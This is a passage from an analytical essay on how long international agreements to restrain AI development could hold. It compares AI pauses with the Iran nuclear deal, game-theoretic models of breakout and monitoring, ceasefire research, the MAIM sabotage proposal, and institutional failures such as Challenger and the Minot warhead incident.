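These are one researcher's judgments, and the top row covers quite different cases. A more efficient algorithm is permanent once everyone has read about it, but one that only forty employees of a single company understand could be forgotten if the company closed and they took other jobs. A saved copy of the code would make the algorithm much easier to recover. The case for putting trained models in the top row is stronger, because it depends only on how easy it is to copy files.

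Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a model that can't safely exist, so governments may pass the point of no return before they recognize it. He wants governments to start tracking chips now and developing ways to monitor their use, which would be useful even if they later decided against a halt.

### How long it would take to rebuild

If a single copy of a dangerous model's weights survived, its owner could have the model running again within a day. If every copy were gone but the papers, chips and researchers remained, a developer would have to repeat the training, which might take months.

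A longer delay would require governments to act before anyone had trained the dangerous model, and then to close the chip factories, let the existing chips wear out and prevent large training runs for a generation or two. A country that wanted to start again would have to rebuild the chip industry as well as relearn how to train large models. China took about nine years to build its first atomic bomb, three times as long as the United States. By that standard, and given how slowly chip manufacturing developed, one or two decades seems a plausible guess for how long restarting AI development would take. It could take much less time if someone had kept a present-day model that could explain the old methods and help to improve them.

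The cost would be enormous, because the same factories make chips for phones and ordinary computers. Nuclear disarmament faces a similar problem. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and changing how people think about the weapons. No leading proposal for AI goes that far. MIRI's treaty would keep existing AI running, and Plan A would keep expert-level AIs in use for years. Either would preserve a large latent capability, meaning the people, chips, know-how and stored models that a restrained country could use to quickly rebuild what it had given up.

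## How long an AI agreement leaves time to answer a secret advance

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is how long a country that breaks an agreement would need to turn its latent capability into a decisive one. Other countries have to notice the breach, agree on what it means and respond effectively before that time runs out. An agreement can therefore fail even if inspectors eventually catch every breach.

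### A year's warning in Iran

The United States wanted the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers to keep Iran about a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Building the weapon itself would take longer. The agreement created this margin by reducing Iran's latent capability. It required Iran to shut down most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and give up nearly all of its enriched stock.

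The margin was meant to last at least ten years and would have shrunk after that even with full compliance. President Obama said in 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero by about the thirteenth year, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (PISM, 2026), a briefing from a Polish think tank, dates the buildup of highly enriched uranium to 2021. *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported an American think tank's estimate that Iran could by then make the fuel for one bomb in 12 days.

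When Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes*. About 42 kilograms would be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. Iran had openly done most of a breakout, because most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes before it reaches 60%.

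Iran had apparently not taken the last step. Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that inspectors regularly visited the main enrichment plants until the attack and reported no diversion of uranium. Since then, Iran has probably been further from a bomb, but outsiders know much less about what it is doing. Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, lost what its director called "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium.

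In May 2026, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to make both the fuel and a weapon, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Timeline Unchanged After Strikes*. The 2015 margin was similar but covered only the fuel. A second bombing campaign in 2026 hadn't changed the American estimate. Seriously damaging the program would require destroying or removing the uranium, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026).

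In November, inspectors still couldn't enter the bombed sites or an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, as reported in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The threat of force meant to stop Iran from building a bomb has therefore also made it harder to check whether it is doing so.

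### Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling thought complete nuclear disarmament would leave many countries in this position. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that perhaps a dozen governments would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to destroy one another's facilities first. Any serious crisis could start a race to rearm, because whoever got the first few bombs could threaten everyone else. He called this "a nervous world" and doubted it would be safer than one in which a few countries keep weapons that can survive an attack.

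His conclusion depends on how quickly countries could rearm. If each needed ten years and everyone could watch, a crisis would give nobody much reason to strike first, but if they needed only a few weeks, waiting even a day might seem reckless. Iran got little safety from staying close to a bomb without building one, a policy that PISM calls folly in light of the war.

An AI agreement could leave less time to answer a secret advance than a nuclear weapons agreement, because a country with a hidden copy of a dangerous model could restart it almost at once. The time a country without a copy needs to build such a model may also shrink, even while everyone obeys the agreement.

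### How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

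In the simplest version of the model, let G be the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own progress per month, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower draws level after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, and the follower at first covers 3.4 units a month through its own research and 13.2 through diffusion. At that combined speed it would catch up in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap narrows, falling to 6.6 units a month at the halfway point, so the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months. A leader that stops therefore has about twice as long as its six-month lead suggests.

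The 12-month figure and the six-month lag both come from the AI Futures Project. From these, Gan calculated that about 80% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from the leader through diffusion, but nobody has measured the actual share.

Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their data centers keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the speed of a country's own research could double with each year of the pause. A secret project that starts later would therefore close the same gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year, and 5.74 months if it started after two.

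Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at the start of such a pause but too slow a year later, even if nobody had cheated in the meantime. If the follower relied on its own research alone, its catch-up time would start at 6 months and fall to 1.7 months after two years. This fall is much steeper than when the follower also learns from the leader, because in this model more chips speed up a country's own research but not diffusion.

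### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then asks when both governments would prefer to keep the agreement. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply (C), 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time (B), and 1.0 if both race (R). A government that keeps waiting while the other advances gets 0.6.

Monitoring would expose a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. The response window, w, is the time within which a finding still allows the other side to respond usefully. The chance that a cheat escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−mw). If the cheat is unlucky, the other side restarts its own program and both end up racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

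C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × B.

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)].

ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With Gan's payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring required.

Monitoring also costs something, and no government will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating instead of racing. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, this sets a ceiling:

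m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the ceiling is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, a secret project would go on for 18 months on average before anyone found it. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the leader can restart immediately, the window is the same as the follower's catch-up time:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Below the ceiling of 0.0556? |
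|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the burden on each country would outweigh the agreement's benefit to it.

Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. A country that cheated under the least monitoring that deters would still succeed 68% of the time. It complies only because the 32% chance of a race lowers the average payoff from cheating to that of cooperating. This is little comfort if a single success could be irreversible, because governments sometimes misjudge their own interests and might cheat anyway. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month even on the first day, about three and a half times what Gan's governments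 are willing to pay for.

The formula also helps explain why bombing Iran had a mixed effect. The chance of catching a cheat in time depends on m multiplied by w. If an attack doubles the time a country needs but cuts inspectors' monthly chance of finding anything to a quarter of what it was, that product falls by half.

### How much the date depends on the assumptions

The example breaks down at month 18.9, but changing one assumption at a time can move that date a long way:

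| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

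Shared safety research makes cooperation less dangerous, and therefore more valuable, without changing the payoff from cheating. This cuts the shortest workable window from 6.89 months to 5.44. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8. The planned pause in the example lasts 36 months, so at month 31.8 the two sides are due to restart before a cheat could catch up, and the model no longer applies.

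All these dates come well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A, but they aren't forecasts of how long the pause would last. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and on control of AI, which produce the payoffs, aren't based on evidence. The dates depend heavily on these payoffs. If the leader expected to have 60% of the control after a race, instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would break down after 2.9 months.

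Overtaking a paused leader also counts as decisive in the model, though the follower may not keep its lead. In the example, suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but then it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than the top human experts first, in month 39.6. A secret advance is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to coerce or sabotage the leader, before the leader passes it again.

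If the most important thing is to reach the most powerful AI first, cheating by the leader is more dangerous than cheating by the follower. Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement could break down at month 12.4.

The danger of a race can also undermine the threat that enforces the pause. With risk figures based on the AI Futures Project's, a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable, and no amount of monitoring would help. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement would break down at month 10.4. People who think a race would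 probably kill everyone therefore can't rely on the threat of one to enforce a pause and need another response, such as disabling the cheater's data centers.

If computing power grows and nothing else improves, each year of a pause leaves less time to respond to a secret advance than the year before. This trend is much more certain than the estimated date.

### Limits on chips and research

The obvious way to stop this is to cap computing power, as the Iran agreement capped centrifuges and uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas among the tools for a pause. The MIRI treaty would track new AI chips from the factory to a monitored data center, and would halt production wherever tracking proved impossible. Its governing council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, to prevent a quick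 breakout. But the draft does not require this limit, and it allows for "modest expansion" as well as the replacement of old chips.

A limit on chip production would have to be severe to stop total computing power from growing in Gan's example. When computing power doubles every six months, three quarters of it is less than a year old. Holding production at the past year's level would add another 75% in the first year. If chips last five years, the total would eventually reach 3.75 times its starting level. Allowing factories only to replace retired chips would keep the total steady, but so few chips would be old enough to retire at first that factories would have to cut production by more than 99%.

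Better training methods could also shorten the time available. Gan assumes that countries that keep the agreement stop all capability research, so only growth in computing power affects when the agreement breaks down. Suppose leaks or illicit research made training four times as efficient every year, slightly faster than the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier years. If better methods work like extra chips, the effect would be the same as computing power doubling every three months, and the agreement would break down at month 10.9. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

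The MIRI treaty restricts research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. Better chips matter because they would add computing power even if the number of chips stayed fixed. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but a few people working on an entirely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, which would make them harder to detect.

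Inspectors also need to find breaches quickly and cheaply. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the technical methods they studied would need years of development, though physical access to data centers could often substitute for them. The MIRI treaty would start with inspectors on site. If they couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. The rule would make cheating easier to spot but wouldn't lengthen breakout time much, because the owner could switch the chips back on.

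The treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would keep their own intelligence operations, and a veto would look suspicious, but the two countries most capable of a breakout would also be best able to delay its discovery.

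A country that wanted to leave openly would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This goes further than the exit rules of earlier arms treaties, which let a country leave with its latent capability intact. The rule would not stop a country that cheated without giving notice, and a country determined to leave might refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow other members to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. They also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as letting the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

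Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence, which would give others time to notice and intervene. But they didn't think the extra time was clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI, because they thought inspectors could track the chips and check how people used them. If inspectors can't do that, keeping the chips would leave other countries much less time to notice a secret advance and intervene.

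## Which settlements hold without an outside enforcer

The sanctions and strikes in MIRI's draft treaty might restrain a small country, but nobody could impose them on the United States or China without unacceptable consequences. An agreement between those two would have to be self-enforcing, meaning each prefers to keep it even if no outside power could punish it for leaving. An externally enforced settlement is like a contract between two companies, which a court can make either honor. A self-enforcing settlement can still take a lot of work, since the parties have to keep watching each other.

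### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two countries each choose every year whether to restrain their AI programs or build as fast as they can. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single year, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if neither built. A court that fined a country more than 2 for building would solve the problem.

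Without a court, the prospect of losing future cooperation can have the same effect. A country that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 this year. If its rival then builds forever, the cheater loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later year. Let d be the value a country places on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

5 − 3 < (3 − 1) × d/(1 − d),

which here means that d must be above one half. If cheating goes unnoticed for n years, dⁿ must be above one half. With d at 0.8, the agreement survives a three-year delay in detection but not a four-year one.

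This assumes that the victim can still retaliate. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Expecting to be neighbors for a long time won't deter either of them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Suppose a secret AI advance has a chance q of bringing permanent dominance, worth 5 a year, and otherwise leads straight to a race worth 1 a year. Cheating is the better choice if 5q + (1 − q) is more than 3, which means q is above one half. The value of d no longer matters, so above that threshold even very patient governments would cheat.

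### Promises that a stronger rival won't keep

Two countries may both want a deal and still be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and works out when the temptation to attack first makes peace impossible to sustain. No division of the disputed prize will keep both countries from attacking if striking first, rather than second, raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the prize's value. If each side's costs are 10% of that value, peace is possible when striking first raises its chance of winning from 45% to 55%, but not when it raises it from 30% to 70%.

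Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, and they had lived in peace with the same military technology before the crisis. AI, by contrast, may change greatly within two years.

A rapid shift in power creates a similar problem even when surprise gives no advantage, and Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism causes both. Suppose a country has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but expects only a 30% chance from next year on, because its rival's AI is improving. The prize is worth 1 a year, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year from then on, and each year counts for 10% less than the one before. War now is worth 0.6 a year, or 6 in total. Waiting is worth at most 2.8, even if the rival hands over the whole prize this year, because from next year the country would accept 0.2 a year rather than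 fight. The rival can promise more, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep that promise.

If the same shift took forty years, the rival could keep the peace by conceding 69% of the prize in the first year and about a percentage point less each year after that. The speed of the shift therefore makes the promise worthless. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of preemptive war before any state develops superintelligence. A verified halt would reduce that risk by slowing the shift, as long as neither side expected to lose badly when development resumed.

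### What makes ceasefires last

Ceasefires are a useful comparison because two enemies have to keep them, usually without a superior power to punish whoever breaks them. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) used data from 1946 to 1998 to estimate how the terms of 48 ceasefires affected the risk of another war, controlling for factors such as how deadly the original war was and whether one side clearly won.

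The article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), estimates that the risk of another war was more than 80% lower after a strong ceasefire agreement than after a weak one. A demilitarized zone at least two kilometers wide along the whole ceasefire line was associated with a reduction of about 90% in that risk. No ceasefire failed when an outside state had explicitly guaranteed it. Joint commissions for settling disputes also worked well, but arms control had no clear effect. Peace was about six times as fragile when the war had threatened one side's existence, which is a bad sign for any AI agreement whose members fear for their survival.

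Peacekeepers can help maintain peace even though they are too lightly armed to stop an invasion. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, explains that they make surprise attacks harder, establish who broke the rules, and keep small incidents from escalating. War resumed in more than half of the cases with peacekeepers, but they were sent to the hardest cases. After accounting for this, Fortna found that they made peace last longer.

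Other studies suggest that the terms matter less than whether both sides find them acceptable. *Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Monitoring may not restrain a government that thinks another war would win it better terms. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) compared kinds of pressure in ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, perhaps because military pressure raised the likely losses from another war.

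*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) challenges Fortna's findings most directly. It expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. There are so few wars to study that adding some can change the result, so Fortna's percentages are a shaky basis for designing a treaty. The case for a buffer doesn't depend on them, because a buffer gives both sides time to see an attack coming. For AI, a buffer would be a wide gap between what an agreement allows and what would be dangerous.

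Wars can be hard to settle when a settlement would leave one side unable to retaliate. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did, and those usually needed an outside guarantor. Rebels who settle normally have to disarm, which leaves them unable to punish a government that breaks its word. An AI agreement that took chips from only one side would put that side in the same position.

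### 1815 and 1919

After the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers of Europe avoided war with one another for almost forty years, until the Crimean War. The settlement after the First World War lasted twenty years. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry attributes such differences to how far the winners limited their own power. A victor that accepts institutions that constrain it gives weaker states less reason to resist, and the institutions become harder to abandon as others rely on them. In 1815, Britain and its allies agreed to consult one another, and within three years they admitted defeated France to their meetings. In 1919, President Wilson designed the League of Nations, but the US Senate refused to let the country join.

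The commitment problem is a rival explanation. France was beaten and closely watched after 1815, and no other power was rising fast enough to upset the balance. Germany after 1919 still had about one and a half times France's population and a large industrial base. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men, but the limit held only if other countries were willing to enforce it. The victors of 1815 also restored the French monarchy, which fits the later pattern Lo and colleagues found.

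Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but under either one, it is hard to rely on a country's promises after it has regained the power to break them. Ikenberry's account also implies that a country leading in AI should bind itself while it is still ahead. Plan A's proposal to share American algorithms with China would be a step in that direction.

### A treaty with a cheap substitute

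The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits much of this to the treaty's restrictions on trade with nonmembers in CFCs and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. Once enough countries had joined, staying outside meant losing suppliers and customers. A fund also helped poorer countries pay to phase out the chemicals.

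Giving up CFCs was cheap because chemical companies could make substitutes. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had cut CFCs alone. The treaty's success is therefore weaker evidence about harder bargains. An article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, also in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, argues that governments often comply well with treaties because the treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway.

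Existing models and specialized systems could partly substitute for superintelligence by providing many of the medical and commercial benefits people hope for. They can't replace it for a government that wants to be stronger than its rivals, because a weaker AI doesn't provide the same military advantage. The substitutes for CFCs were more complete, since refrigerators that use them keep food just as cold.

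A closer counterpart to the trade rules would be a coalition refusing to sell chips to countries outside an agreement. This would put real pressure on most states. It would work less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, and wouldn't work against the United States if it left the agreement. The pressure would also weaken as algorithmic progress reduced the number of chips a dangerous project needed.

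### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect sabotage from its rivals, who would have reason to act whether they thought the state would keep control of the AI or lose it.

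The sabotage could start with spying and covert damage to training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. States would make these steps known in advance and build data centers far from cities to make an attack less likely to grow into a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a state could escape sabotage by putting its data centers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and give rivals time to sabotage it.

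A settlement that rests on the threat of sabotage wouldn't need a treaty, since each state would act to protect itself. But each would have to judge that sabotage was worth the risk. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, sabotage works half the time, and retaliation would do 30 units of harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the state is more than 60% sure that the rival would otherwise succeed, and it may not be that sure until it is too late to stop the rival.

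RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM depends on preventive attacks against progress that outsiders may struggle to measure. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM as better than the alternatives in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

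The original proposal also has a partial answer. Spying on most AI companies is easy, and a state that can threaten sabotage can demand inspections in return for holding back. Such a deal might work before an attack, but the bombing of Iran suggests it would work less well afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want states to use the time to build up inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centers, modeled on the now-defunct Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. MAIM does little about terrorists, who have no large data center to threaten, so for them their strategy relies on controlling chips and model weights.

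### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that stopping must be against a country's interest. In their game, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state gets 1 if it safely reaches superintelligence first and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a state's chance of coming first, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C.

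For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause can hold if C is at least | Pausing is best even if the rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all; fairly predictable technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all; less predictable technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff; fairly predictable technology | 0.8 | 5.9 |

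A C of 1.6 means that losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. In the first row, if C is 3, a state does better by pausing as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 52%.

Suppose instead that one side has a large lead and would win an even contest 88% of the time, with the other assumptions as in the first row. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other.

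The model favors a moratorium by assuming that pausing removes all the risk while still letting one of the two states reach superintelligence, so neither gives up the prize by pausing. The game also ends when one state wins, although in reality the loser might build a dangerous system later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

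What governments do depends on how large they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the new AI safety institutes. Governments gave up little by signing the declaration or setting up institutes, so these steps are weak evidence that any of them would give up a lead. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Still, the paper shows that a race isn't inevitable just because states are selfish.

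### How durable settlements wear out

A settlement among rivals lasts longer when several conditions hold together, but each can weaken without anyone deciding to end the settlement:

| What keeps the parties in | How it can erode |
|---|---|
| Future cooperation is worth more than cheating now | A leader facing a war or a lost election cares less about later years |
| A cheat can't win before others respond | More chips or better algorithms shorten the time available |
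| Power shifts slowly | A breakthrough lets one side pull ahead within months |
| Both sides trust the same source of facts | Inspectors lose credibility after failures, as UN observers in Kashmir did |
| Outsiders lose trade or technology | They develop their own suppliers |
| Both sides accept the terms | The terms reflect an old balance of power |
| Both sides fear a catastrophe | Years without one make the danger look exaggerated |

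Safety research can also weaken a pause that depends on fear. In the first row of Roussel and colleagues' game, cutting the risk of losing control from 15% to 5% raises the severity of catastrophe needed for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9. Two governments that had avoided a race because it was too dangerous might start one once it became somewhat safer, even though a 5% chance of catastrophe remained.

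## Whether guardian institutions keep their purpose and the public keeps paying

The inspectors, regulators and company boards that limit AI danger can fail even if no government breaks an agreement. People inside an institution may stop doing its job, or the public may stop paying for it. If each had a 10% chance of happening in any decade, and the two were independent, an institution would have only a 12% chance of getting through a century without either. Institutions can recover from such lapses, so it matters how often they happen and how soon somebody notices.

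### How a breach comes to look safe

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA had come to accept damage to those seals.

Engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never reach the seals. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found heat damage on one. They studied it, decided there was still a margin of safety, and kept flying. Worse damage followed, and each safe return helped justify accepting a little more. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to departures from a standard until they treat them as normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster company advised waiting for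 warmer weather. They couldn't prove that the cold was dangerous, and managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, so stricter punishment for violations would not have helped.

A run of successes was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The accident happened on the program's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were almost certain if the managers were right, but still 79% likely if the engineers were right, so the record barely favored the managers. Over the whole program, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

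NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights with usable photographs, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. It had repeated its mistake 17 years after the highly public loss of Challenger.

### Six warheads nobody missed

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. They thought all twelve carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber sat overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day, and sat there for hours before anyone noticed. The Air Force had lost track of six nuclear weapons for about 36 hours. An accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely, since nobody had armed the warheads, but the lack of a special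 guard would have made them easier to steal.

Several crews failed to check the missiles when they should have. The Air Force's investigation found that airmen had stopped following the required procedures and were relying on an informal schedule. A Defense Science Board inquiry led by Larry Welch, a retired general, blamed a decline in attention to nuclear work since the end of the Cold War. In 1992 the Air Force had closed Strategic Air Command, which existed mainly for nuclear war, and given its bombers to a command focused mostly on conventional wars.

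This is mission drift, in which other aims gradually replace an institution's founding purpose. Other work was more urgent and did more for a career, so fewer people became good at handling nuclear weapons, though nobody had decided that the weapons no longer needed care. The skill faded much as it had among the makers of Fogbank, except that here the work continued and looked normal from outside.

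The Air Force relieved several commanders in response. In June 2008, after the discovery that the Air Force had also mistakenly shipped missile parts to Taiwan, the defense secretary removed its civilian head and its top general. A new command took over the nuclear forces in 2009. Yet in 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of officers who kept watch over nuclear missiles in Montana had cheated on their proficiency tests. Passing wasn't enough for promotion, because commanders expected nearly perfect scores. An inquiry can restore attention to a neglected job, but it can also lead people to appear attentive when they aren't.

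### What the near-accidents taught

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of American nuclear forces for near-accidents to compare two theories. The first is that an organization can run dangerous technology almost without error if its leaders put safety first, add backups and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that some accidents are bound to happen in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Nuclear command should have fit the first theory well, since few organizations have had more money or discipline.

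Sagan found more trouble than the optimists' theory predicts. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at nearby airfields. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to jets carrying nuclear weapons, believing that a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

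Backups also created new dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland. The plane was watching an early-warning radar station so that, if commanders lost contact with the station, they could tell whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. If the plane had crashed into the station, they would have lost contact with both at once, just as they would have in an attack.

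Sagan also found that the military learned less from these events than it could have. Commanders had reasons to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, blame an individual, or present the outcome as proof that the system worked. No accidental nuclear war occurred, but that doesn't show the safeguards were good, because a system with a 1% annual chance of disaster would get through forty years without one about two thirds of the time.

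### Why flying kept getting safer

Commercial aviation is the best counterexample. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The death rate fell nearly fortyfold, and it kept falling after flying had become safe enough for most people to stop worrying about it.

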